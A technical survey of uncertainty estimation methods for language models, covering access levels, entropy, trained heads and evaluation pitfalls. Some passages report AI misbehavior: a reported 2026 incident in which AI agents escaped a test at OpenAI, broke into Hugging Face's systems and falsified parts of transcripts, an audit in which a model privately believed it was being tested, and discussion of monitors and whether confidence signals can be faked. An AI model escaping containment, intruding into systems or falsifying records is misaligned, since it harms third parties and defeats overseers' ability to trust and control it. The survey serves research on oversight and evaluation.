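The epistemic head is trained so that its output $e$ matches the size of the prediction error, which the paper also rescales. The aleatoric head is trained so that its output $a$ matches $H$, the entropy of the labels several people gave. If three of five people label a review positive about the food and two label it unsure, $H$ is 0.97 bits.

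Without the stop-gradient, training could lower the first loss by changing the prediction $p$ until its error matched $e$. More generally, rewarding a model for its head's score can make the score unreliable.

Each loss depends on only one head's weights, so neither head's training can affect the other. But this separation doesn't determine what the scores measure. If a predictor gives 50% for both the coin and the churches, its error $|p - c|$ is always 0.5, so an ideal "epistemic" head outputs the same value for both, although only the churches involve missing knowledge. The aleatoric head distinguishes the two cases because, like Johnson and colleagues' pairs, it uses more than one answer per question in training.

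In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores was near zero, compared with above 0.7 for the comparison methods. Their training loss can include a penalty on this correlation, although they report that separate heads alone reduce it substantially. Low correlation doesn't show that either score measures what it should, so the team also checked each score against its target. The aleatoric score followed disagreement among annotators, and the epistemic score responded more to prediction errors and the amount of training data.

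## What access each method needs

An auxiliary head reads hidden states, so only someone who can run the model's weights can use one. Most people who use the strongest language models receive only text. There are roughly five levels of access:

- control of pretraining, including the loss and the design of the backbone
- fine-tuning, which changes the weights of a finished model
- frozen weights, which allow someone to read every hidden state and compute gradients
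- token probabilities, usually for a few of the likeliest tokens at each position
- text only

Each level of access normally includes the ones below it, but fine-tuning through a provider's service can be an exception. If the customer only supplies examples and the provider updates the weights, the customer can train the model to state its confidence but can't attach a head.

At the fourth level, how much can be recovered depends on how many token probabilities are available. Someone with the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens and a copy of the output head can solve for the normalized final hidden state. The 20 highest probabilities give only 19 independent log ratios, and so only 19 equations for the state's hundreds or thousands of unknown coordinates.

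The table gives the least access at which each family of methods works, based on the versions that researchers have tested.

| Method | Least access | Labels | Stored data | Added training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained ensemble | pretraining | none | several models | several full runs | several times |
| Distance-preserving backbone with Gaussian-process head | pretraining | ordinary targets | one matrix | a constraint at every step | small |
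| "I don't know" token | fine-tuning | none | none | about a billion tokens | none |
| Reward for honest confidence | fine-tuning | right or wrong | none | minutes to days | a few more tokens, or a written analysis |
| Pair prediction | fine-tuning | two independent answers | none | fine-tuning | one more scoring pass |
| Auxiliary head with adapters | fine-tuning | true or false claims | none | head and adapters | small |
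| Auxiliary head alone | frozen weights | right or wrong | none | small network | about 5% in one test |
| Evidential head or epinet | frozen weights | ordinary targets | none | small network | small |
| Distance from training states | frozen weights | none | a summary of the states | one pass over the examples | small |
| Similarity-Distance-Magnitude | frozen weights | right or wrong | every training state | small network | a search for neighbors |
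| Gradient norm | frozen weights | none | none | none | one backward pass |
| Entropy | token probabilities | none | none | none | about 2% |
| Repeated sampling | text | none | none | none | about six times |
| Asking for a confidence | text | none | none | none | a few more tokens |

### Why the methods need what they need

Methods need control of pretraining when they depend on something that can't easily be added later. Models that share half their training lose most of the spread that separate runs would have produced, so the members of a good ensemble have to separate early. Adding a constraint to every layer of a finished model would change its outputs. A loss meant to preserve a signal that fades during pretraining would have to act before the signal is gone.

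Whether a method needs fine-tuning or can work with frozen weights mostly depends on whether the uncertainty has to appear in the text. To state its confidence, a model has to write different text, so its weights have to change. A head outputs the uncertainty as a separate number, so the model's weights and text can stay the same.

The stored data can be the hardest requirement to meet. A distance score needs the model's training data, which Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, note is typically unavailable even for supposedly open models. Substituting other text can distort the result. They fine-tuned a small text classifier on posts from 20 newsgroups, then estimated its uncertainty using posts from only one group of topics at a time. Relative to estimates from the full data, uncertainty was lowest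 on the topics the substitute covered. With computing posts as the substitute, the relative uncertainty was 0.28 on computing and 1.88 on the "talk" groups, where 1 is the average across topics. A distance head fitted to a convenient collection of web pages could likewise measure similarity to those pages instead of similarity to the training data. Someone who fine-tunes a classifier has its fine-tuning data and avoids most of this problem.

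Grünefeld and colleagues also rule out two older methods for the models they tested. Dropout gives a meaningful spread only if the model was trained with dropout, and these models were not. The Laplace approximation needs the training data because it estimates how tightly that data constrains each weight.

### Two theorems about supervisors who see only text

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that nobody can verify from a model's text alone whether the model is honest about what it knows. They prove two impossibility results and propose that providers export each token's entropy along with the text.

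Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world the study exists, and in the other it doesn't. They define honesty as giving the right answer in the first world and abstaining in the second, each with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the model's response depends only on the question $q$, its probabilities $\pi$ are the same in both worlds and would have to satisfy

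$$\pi(\text{right answer} \mid q) + \pi(\text{abstain} \mid q) \ge 2(1-\varepsilon)$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the two probabilities would have to add up to more than 1, which is impossible. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they would have to add up to at least 1.8.

This proof uses only the model's response probabilities and involves no supervisor, so showing a supervisor more information can't affect it. With fixed weights, the entropy and every hidden state also depend only on the question, so they too are identical in the two worlds. The paper's abstract presents exported entropy as an escape from the impossibility, but in their more careful later discussion, Mason and Anand escape the first theorem by giving the model outside information, such as retrieved documents.

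The first theorem is also limited to facts that had no effect on the model's weights. It assumes the same weights in both worlds, but if the study had existed before training, text about it might have changed them. For facts that had no effect, abstaining in both worlds is the sensible policy, and most people would call it honest, but Mason and Anand's definition counts it as a failure in the world where the study exists.

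The second theorem concerns a model that can consult documents and a supervisor with a limited budget for checking answers. If checking a plausible answer exceeds that budget in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same question and answer in each and gives the same reward, which changes the weights in the same way. Mason and Anand conclude that no training on such rewards can teach the model to give the answer in one world and abstain in the other.

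Exported entropy can affect this result. If the model finds the study in one world and nothing in the other, its entropy may differ, and the supervisor can then reward the two cases differently. If the model's input is the same in both worlds, its entropy is too, and the supervisor can't use it to tell them apart.

The step from equal updates to "no training can teach this" is also weaker than the rest of the proof. Mason and Anand used the proof assistant Lean to check that the updates are equal, but they argue for this step informally. Equal updates on one pair of cases don't prevent a model from learning the difference elsewhere, on questions that are easy to check. For example, a model trained with RLCR only on questions with known answers also gave informative confidence estimates on new questions.

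Mason and Anand expect entropy to be hard to fake, because a model under standard training can't adjust it separately from correctness. Huang and colleagues found confident errors after post-training, which is evidence against this. Rewarding a model for its entropy would also create an incentive to change it, and Mason and Anand leave open how reliable the signal would then be.

### Entropy on 200 questions

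To measure what entropy adds, Mason and Anand wrote 100 questions with known answers and 100 unanswerable ones. Twenty of the answerable questions were about true but implausible facts, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings. The unanswerable ones asked about invented people, papers, events and citations, or about things no model could know, such as future events. Four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters responded to all 200. A response counted as correct if the model gave the right answer or, for an unanswerable question, declined to answer.

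The models were correct 75.8% of the time. The team ranked the 800 responses by how suspicious they looked and simulated checking the top 10%, 20% or 30%, replacing any fabrications found with an abstention. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The rows for random and perfect selection are calculated from the 24.2% error rate, assuming that checking a wrong response always corrects it.

| How responses are selected for checking | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
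|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfectly | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

Checking the 30% of responses ranked most suspicious by entropy corrected about 60% of the errors, compared with 49% when ranked by length, which anyone can measure from the text. Entropy's advantage over length was 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, or 20 to 31 responses out of 800. Exporting entropy added about 2.4% to the running cost.

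The paper's headline AUROC of 0.757 for entropy measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, not right responses from wrong ones. A model that declines to discuss an invented treaty has responded correctly, but the AUROC improves if its entropy is high. Entropy also ranked the questions similarly in all four models, with an average rank correlation of 0.762. Mason and Anand interpret this as evidence that the signal generalizes, but it also suggests that entropy mostly reflected the kind of question rather than what each model had learned.

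The models' text was more informative than the paper's argument implies. When the team asked the models how confident they were, the AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, because the models reported higher confidence on fabrications. Reversing the score would give an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72, not far below that of entropy, though a reversed score might fail badly on ordinary questions.

Entropy failed to identify invented citations because models produced them fluently and with low entropy, while real references, which require specific details, had higher entropy. To fix this, Mason and Anand look up whether the cited source exists. The lookup needs no access to the model, and it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points at the two larger budgets.

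The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabricated responses generally have high or low entropy. In one figure caption, plausible fabrications have high entropy, while in another, fabricated responses have lower entropy than answers to knowable questions. Anyone using entropy this way would first have to establish the direction on their own data. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" also does so with low entropy, just as when it states a fact it has learned, so the AUROC on unanswerable questions could fall as the model becomes more honest.

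Partial access can be enough for this signal. Mason and Anand tested five more models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, through a commercial service that returned only the top five token probabilities. Entropy computed from those five probabilities had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.88.

### Estimators that need weights but no training

Anyone who can read a model's hidden states can compute uncertainty scores that need no labels or training. A head is worth training only if it does better than these scores.

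Grünefeld and colleagues measure how sensitive an answer's probability $p$ is to small changes in the model's weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of $p$ with respect to all the weights, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix that describes how uncertain the weights remain after training. For small changes, the variance of $p$ is approximately

$$g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is far too large to compute for a language model, so the method replaces it with the identity matrix. The estimate is then $\|g\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. For an answer of several tokens, the method uses the average token probability as $p$.

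$\Sigma$ is the part of the formula that reflects how much data the model has seen, so replacing it with the identity matrix loses that information. A million coin tosses in the training data would shrink $\Sigma$ in the directions that matter for the coin, but nothing would shrink it for the village churches. Grünefeld and colleagues defend the approximation partly with tests on small classification problems, where their estimate had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.99 with a much more computationally intensive Bayesian calculation.

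The gradient is also closely tied to output confidence. In a choice between two answers, where $v$ is the difference between their logits and $\theta$ stands for the weights,

$$\|g\|^2 = p^2(1-p)^2 \left\|\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta}\right\|^2$$

The factor in front is about 640 times smaller at 99% confidence than at 50%, so a confident error gets a low score unless its logits are extremely sensitive to the weights.

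The team also estimates aleatoric uncertainty by averaging $p(1-p)$ over tokens, which needs only token probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers from four language models.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy over sampled answers | 0.52 | 0.51 |
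| Average of $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared gradient length | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Last two combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Most of the combined score's performance came from $p(1-p)$. Adding the gradient raised the AUROC by 0.03 on TruthfulQA and by 0.01 on TriviaQA, where the gain could be due to chance. The method's clearest advantage is speed. It ran 46 to 107 times as fast as the methods in the first three rows, not counting the time to write the answer. The scale of its scores differs between models, and a classifier trained on the scores from three models did no better than guessing on the fourth.

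Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, perturb hidden states instead of weights. For each token, they mix the states from the last five layers using random weights that sum to one, then pass the mixture through the final normalization and the output head. They repeat this ten times, average the ten distributions and compute the entropy of the average. They call the result epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy of an average also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

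The resampling needs no training, but the reported score comes from a small network that reads the sequence of token entropies and learns from labels marking which answers differ too much from a reference. The test used one 8-billion-parameter model that interprets images and text, and the task was to infer people's intentions. The AUROC for errors was 0.63 on social media posts, compared with 0.58 for average token entropy, and 0.55 on shopping data, compared with 0.51. The method needed about as much computation as entropy, while repeated sampling needed six times as much. The ablations in the main text remove parts of the trained network but never the resampling, so the improvement may come mostly from the labels.

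The best training-free score in Grünefeld and colleagues' comparison differed between question sets, so no single score can serve as the baseline for trained heads. Some trained heads, such as Shelmanov and colleagues', beat the training-free scores by a clear margin, but Obeso and colleagues' linear head sometimes did worse than plain entropy.

### What providers expose

Outsiders have at least the third level of access to models whose weights anyone can download. For commercial models, even token probabilities are often unavailable. OpenAI's interface can return the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4.1 nano, as a user confirms in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. But according to a user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, token probabilities have not been available for any OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing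 before it answers, since o1-preview. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are a partial exception. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting token probabilities from both with reasoning switched off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed format. For Google's Gemini, a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirms that the OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't return them, though this doesn't settle what Gemini's native interface offers. These are forum posts about models older than GPT-6 Astra, and providers can change their interfaces at any time. The posts fit the trend Mason and Anand describe, in which early interfaces exposed token probabilities but those for the newest models typically return only text.

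Token probabilities would also be less informative for reasoning models. Suppose a model reasons its way to the first village and then writes its answer. The answer may have a probability near 100% given that reasoning, even if half of all attempts would have reached the second village. Detecting this split would require running the model repeatedly on the same question.

Providers can use internal signals that they don't share. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. One reason for the work is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only what the model writes may miss more.

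*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from it. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt state match the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

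Anthropic's monitoring work, which targets misaligned behavior rather than gaps in knowledge, shows that a provider can read internal states while serving customers. An auxiliary head needs the same access. But a tool trained to reconstruct hidden states could miss a weak uncertainty signal, because omitting a small component barely increases the reconstruction error.

### What outside evaluators can verify

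When a provider exports only text, an outsider with a list of questions and known answers can still measure how often the model makes things up and whether its stated confidence is calibrated. Outsiders can't verify a single answer that takes too much work to check, or find out what produced it. Mason and Anand conclude that users and auditors can't verify the honesty of such a model and that only the provider can, which is too strong as a general claim.

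| Claim | Least access needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence is calibrated | text |
| A provider's uncertainty score ranks errors well | text and the score |
| That score does better than entropy | token probabilities |
| Hidden states contain more than the output shows | frozen weights |
| Training preserved or removed the signal | checkpoints saved during training |

The first three checks also need questions with known answers. The second check is the most practical for a commercial model, because the provider can keep the weights private and release only the score. An evaluator could measure how well the score works, but couldn't tell whether it comes from hidden states, from the output, or from a separate model that judges how hard the question is.

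Evaluators can also test whether reported token probabilities are genuine by comparing them with how often the tokens appear in repeated samples. This works for the first token of an answer if the model answers without reasoning beforehand. If the model reasons before answering, each sample contains different reasoning, and the answer token has its own probabilities in each one.

Sometimes evaluators have even less than ordinary text access. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR reported that it couldn't query the main model involved. Investigators who have only saved transcripts can't draw a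 second sample or ask a follow-up question, so they can't use even the measures of uncertainty that take the least compute. METR also found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. If that access includes hidden states and training checkpoints, those evaluators could check every claim in the table.

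## How to test whether uncertainty information was preserved

An evaluator with access to hidden states still has to decide what to measure. A high AUROC alone doesn't show that a head adds anything to the ordinary output, because the score could be high for other reasons. The table lists five questions, a test for each, and something that could pass the test without being very useful.

| Question | Test | What could still pass |
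|---|---|---|
| Do the probabilities match how often answers are right? | calibration error | the model's average accuracy, reported every time |
| Does the score rank wrong answers as more uncertain? | AUROC, selective-risk curve | a copy of entropy |
| Does it add to output confidence? | extra errors caught with the same number of flags | a detector of hard subjects |
| Does it track ignorance and not ambiguity? | matched questions, or several answers per question | a detector of vague wording |
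| Does it work on new subjects? | subjects left out of training | a general sense of what is hard for any model |

A head that passes all five tests may be using a signal that the backbone would have contained anyway. To show that a training method preserved the signal, an evaluator also needs to test an otherwise identical model trained without that method.

### Calibration and avoidable loss

Calibration error is noisy on small test sets, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually look slightly miscalibrated. If 100 answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that is right will typically differ by chance from 70% by about 4 percentage points.

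Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) could check this directly in *ProbabilityBench* because they invented the worlds in their questions. A program generates all the facts of a case, including the outcome, and writes a memo that leaves some of them out, so the exact probability of the outcome given the memo is known. In two of their three worlds, a common estimator of calibration error gave a nonzero result even for the true probabilities.

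One memo describes a paper with an 86% chance of acceptance. A model that predicts 70% has an expected log loss of 0.686 bits. Of this, 0.584 bits is the entropy of the outcome, which no reader of the memo could avoid, and 0.102 bits is due to the model's error. A forecaster that predicts the overall acceptance rate for every memo is calibrated, but its avoidable loss equals all the information the memos contain about the outcome.

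For real questions, nobody knows the unavoidable part of the loss. But it is the same for two forecasters judged on the same answers, so the difference between their losses estimates the difference in their avoidable loss.

### Selective risk

"Selective-risk curve" is another name for the risk–coverage curve that Eusebi and colleagues used. Suppose a score ranks five answers as below, most confident first.

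| Answers kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer in the score's order | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Error rate among those kept | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Error rate with a perfect order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The area under the curve is about 0.20 for this score and 0.13 for a perfect order. A random order would average 0.40.

The raw area mixes the quality of the answers with the quality of the score. A model that gets only one answer in five wrong and orders its answers at random also has an expected area of 0.20. To judge the score alone, evaluators normalize the area:

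$$\frac{\text{area} - \text{perfect}}{\text{random} - \text{perfect}}$$

This value is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, and here it is 0.25. Both versions are worth reporting, because users care about the errors that remain and designers want to know whether the head works.

### What a head adds to entropy

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and entropy flags 10 of the wrong ones. Head B flags 12 wrong answers, including the same 10. Head C flags only 8, but entropy missed all 8.

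| | Wrong answers caught alone | Missed by entropy | Caught together with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head B | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Head C | 8 | 8 | 18 |

C is the weaker detector alone and the more useful addition.

These counts leave out false alarms. Suppose entropy flagged 20 answers to catch its 10 errors, and C flagged 20 others to catch its 8. Picking 20 of the remaining 80 answers at random would catch 2.5 errors on average, so C does much better than chance. But the two detectors together flag 40 answers to catch 18 errors. If entropy alone caught 15 errors with a looser cutoff that also flagged 40 answers, C would add only 3. If C had needed 60 flags to catch its 8 errors, it would have been almost worthless, because 60 random flags would catch 7.5 on average.

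In a fair test, the evaluator uses separate data to fit a simple formula that combines entropy with the head's score, then compares the formula with entropy alone at the same number of flags. Carmichael's confidence-controlled correlations test the same thing without requiring a cutoff.

### Ignorance or ambiguity

Most test sets contain only questions with one right answer, so they can't show whether a score distinguishes ignorance from ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) introduces 539 sets of three matched questions. The first version has a single right answer. The second has several, any of which is acceptable, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out key context, so the right response is to ask what the user means. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked every one.

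The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, using a measure that is 0 for random rejection of answers and 1 for perfect rejection. All 16 did worse once other kinds of uncertainty were present. The table shows three of them.

| Score | One right answer | Several acceptable answers | One-answer and vague questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
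| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Questions with several acceptable answers raised the uncertainty scores even when the model's answer was right. Vague questions lowered the scores, because models often pick one interpretation and answer it confidently. The study didn't test heads that read hidden states, so it's unknown whether they do better on these questions.

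Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report a steeper decline in *The Illusion of Certainty*, with estimators performing almost at random on ambiguous questions. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and uncertainty score tested. This result supports measuring ambiguity separately, although the method needs training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear.

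A wrong answer also doesn't reliably show that a model lacked the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates, then asked separately about the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. In one Claude configuration, about 61% of the wrong choices came on questions where the model got both facts right. At most 5.5% of errors came on questions where the model knew neither fact. A head trained on right and wrong answers therefore learns to predict many failures of reasoning or retrieval as well as gaps in knowledge.

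### Joint log-loss

Joint log-loss, the training loss of pair prediction, can also be used to test any model. For two answers, the loss is $-\log_2 P(y_1, y_2)$. The table compares forecasters that all give each individual answer a probability of 50%, both for two tosses of a fair coin and for two informed people's answers to the question about the village churches.

| Forecast | Two coin tosses | Two answers about the churches |
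|---|---|---|
| 25% for each possible pair, every time | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 45% for each matching pair, 5% for each differing pair, every time | 2.74 bits | 1.15 bits |
| The first for the coin, the second for the churches | 2 bits | 1.15 bits |

The single-answer loss is 1 bit in every case, so an ordinary test would rate the forecasters equally. Joint log-loss favors the forecaster that correctly distinguishes the types of uncertainty.

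A language model's joint loss on two answers to the same question is its loss on the first answer plus its loss on the second when the prompt already contains the first. A model might do well on questions with one fixed answer by copying the answer it has just read. The test set therefore has to include questions whose answers vary, where copying increases the loss.

Linked questions can replace repeated answers. Someone who doesn't know which of two villages has the older church should give each village 50%, both for that question and for which has the newer church. But the two answers must differ. A model that accounts for this has a total log loss of 1 bit on the pair, while one that treats the questions as independent has a loss of 2 bits.

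### Regret instead of unfamiliar inputs

Many methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty were tested on other tasks, mainly spotting unfamiliar inputs and choosing useful training examples. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) argues that both are weak substitutes and proposes measuring regret instead. Regret is the model's expected loss on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction for it.

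Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one photograph, and a classifier gives each label 50%. Its expected log loss is 1 bit and its regret is zero. On a second photograph, everyone says "cat", but the classifier gives "cat" only 55%. Its loss is 0.86 bits, all of it regret. Someone trying to avoid losses should withhold the prediction for the ambiguous photograph first, while someone looking for gaps in the model's knowledge should start with the clear one.

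The best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs uses the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

which contains nothing about the model's answers. If a test mixed English questions with French ones as the unfamiliar kind, a head that recognized French would get a perfect score, even if the model answered equally well in both languages.

Choosing training examples is a different problem, because an example's value depends on how much it improves the retrained model across all inputs. Not knowing one stranger's birthday causes a large regret on that question, but learning the date wouldn't help with any other. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by choosing examples by their true regret. On most of their datasets with several labels per image, this did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Choosing by plain entropy generally did better.

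#### How the methods rank

The team compared 14 methods on 10,000 photographs with about fifty human labels each, and took the true probabilities from those labels, as Johnson and colleagues did. They replaced the error rate in the selective-risk curve with regret and normalized the area as above. The table gives the ranks of five methods, most of them described in earlier sections. SWAG averages predictions over weights sampled around snapshots of one network late in training.

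| Method | Spotting similar but unfamiliar images | Choosing training examples | Ordering regret (normalized area) | Regret left (raw area) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential head | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 90.3% |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 90.0% |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 94.6% |
| Density fitted after training | 2 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 95.2% |
| Ensemble of five | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 95.9% |

Across all 14 methods, the ranking by regret had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking on similar but unfamiliar images, 0.04 with that on very different images, and 0.18 with that on choosing training examples. Chance differences between training runs don't explain these low correlations, since the regret rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93.

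Normalized scores can hide poor predictions. The evidential head was best at ordering its own regrets but worst on the regret that remained, because its predictions were poor to begin with. Its rank at ordering regret also depended on the loss, falling from first to thirteenth when the Brier penalty replaced log loss.

Ordinary selective prediction ranked the methods in almost the same order as regret did, with a correlation of 0.96. It needs only one label per input, but its agreement with regret depends on the data. Total loss and regret put these photographs in nearly the same order, so the test could hardly distinguish a measure of ignorance from a measure of difficulty. For 13 of the 14 methods, the estimate labelled "aleatoric" ranked the images by regret better than the one labelled "epistemic" did. On two other datasets, where loss and regret differed more, combining a method's two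 estimates typically brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best achievable result than using the better estimate alone.

All of this concerns images. Few questions in language come with fifty independent answers, so an evaluator would have to collect them or use a much larger model's prediction in place of the best possible one, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did.

### Summarizing a spread

Heads that output several predictions need a rule for turning them into one score, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the head. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarized the same predictions from each network in two ways. The distribution-based version gives every prediction equal weight. The set-based version keeps only the lowest and highest probability for each class and treats everything consistent with those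 limits as possible. If four models give the first village 10% and a fifth gives it 90%, the distribution has an average of 26%, while the set is the range from 10% to 90%.

Wang and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty for each version, and neither version won overall. In selective prediction on CIFAR-10, all six measures gave similar average accuracy over all rejection rates (97.6% to 98.2%), partly because the networks made few errors. For telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.83, and a set-based measure scored highest. Wang and colleagues consider this the more sensitive test. It is more sensitive to unfamiliarity, but a larger difference between measures on it need not mean a better estimate of regret.

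Some measures have clear limits. One set-based measure subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest. For a two-way question, it gives 1 bit whether the probability could be anything from 0% to 50% or anything from 0% to 100%. The measure that did best at detecting unfamiliar images requires a calculation over every subset of the classes, which is impossible for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

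Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that the entropy of the prediction isn't enough, however one splits it. Disagreement among $M$ models can contribute at most $\log_2 M$ bits. If five models are each certain of a different birthday for a stranger, their disagreement is 2.3 bits, whereas a uniform distribution over the days of the year has 8.5 bits of entropy.

In their test, a five-network ensemble classified a mixture of familiar photographs and house numbers. The house numbers were concentrated among the high-entropy images, but so were many familiar photographs, and the networks' disagreement was not systematically higher on the house numbers. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a model should also estimate how likely the input itself is:

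$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

"Joint" here refers to an input and its answer, whereas in joint log-loss it refers to several answers. The added term $p(x)$ could show that an input is strange, but not whether the model's answer to it is wrong, for the same reason that detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't measure regret. The limit of $\log_2 M$ matters less for questions with few possible answers. On a two-way question, two models can already disagree by one bit, which is the maximum.

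### Wrong labels

Every test that uses right and wrong answers depends on someone deciding which are which. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for what happens when a share $p$ of the labels are flipped at random:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

If 10% of the correctness labels are flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 when right and wrong answers are equally common. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, the same rate of label errors means that half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.65.

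Systematic grading errors can change which method scores best, while random errors affect all methods alike. ROUGE, a common automatic grader, counts the words that an answer shares with a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) graded the same answers with ROUGE and with a language model as judge. For Mistral 7B on one set of factual questions, the AUROC of a score based on average token probability fell from 0.85 under ROUGE to 0.58 under the judge. A measure of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy had the highest AUROC under ROUGE, at 0.93, but fell to 0.68 under the judge, where entropy over meanings was highest at 0.73. For a Llama model, switching from ROUGE to the judge raised some scores and lowered others.

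In a sample of 200 answers chosen to include many disagreements, people confirmed 74% of the errors that the judge reported and about 40% of those that ROUGE reported.

Researchers can easily make a method look better by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 scores using an average over several judges, and the score based on the least likely token was in the top three 12.5% of the time. When they picked the grader most favorable to that score, it was in the top three 50% of the time. Using a single judge also adds noise to the AUROC, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences that papers report. Using four judges roughly halved this noise, and using more than about ten helped little.

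### Answer length

Answer length can affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness label. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Only one of its six words matches, so the usual ROUGE score is 0.29, just under a common cutoff of 0.3, and the grader marks the answer wrong. Longer answers also tend to have lower total probability, so an uncertainty score based on that probability appears to detect an error even though the answer is correct.

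In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that any influence shared by the uncertainty score and the grader biases the AUROC rather than just adding noise. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive with real methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under language-model judges.

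They recommend using such judges after checking them against human judgments on each new task. The judge should also be a different model from the one that supplies the uncertainty score, since a single model might make the same mistakes in both roles.

### Topics, and new subjects

A probe can predict errors well just by recognizing the subject of a question. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong on one subject and 50 of 100 wrong on another, a score that depends only on the subject has an AUROC of 0.74 over all 200 questions but 0.50 within each subject. The simplest checks are to compute the AUROC within each subject and to compare the probe with a baseline that uses each subject's average error rate. Liang and colleagues' probe on capitals, languages and continents would have failed the second check.

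Testing detectors on subjects left out of training is stricter, and many fail. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors that use hidden states were close to random outside their training data, and that elaborate ones had no clear advantage over linear probes. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons associated with hallucination differed across six fields of knowledge in five small models, which may explain these failures.

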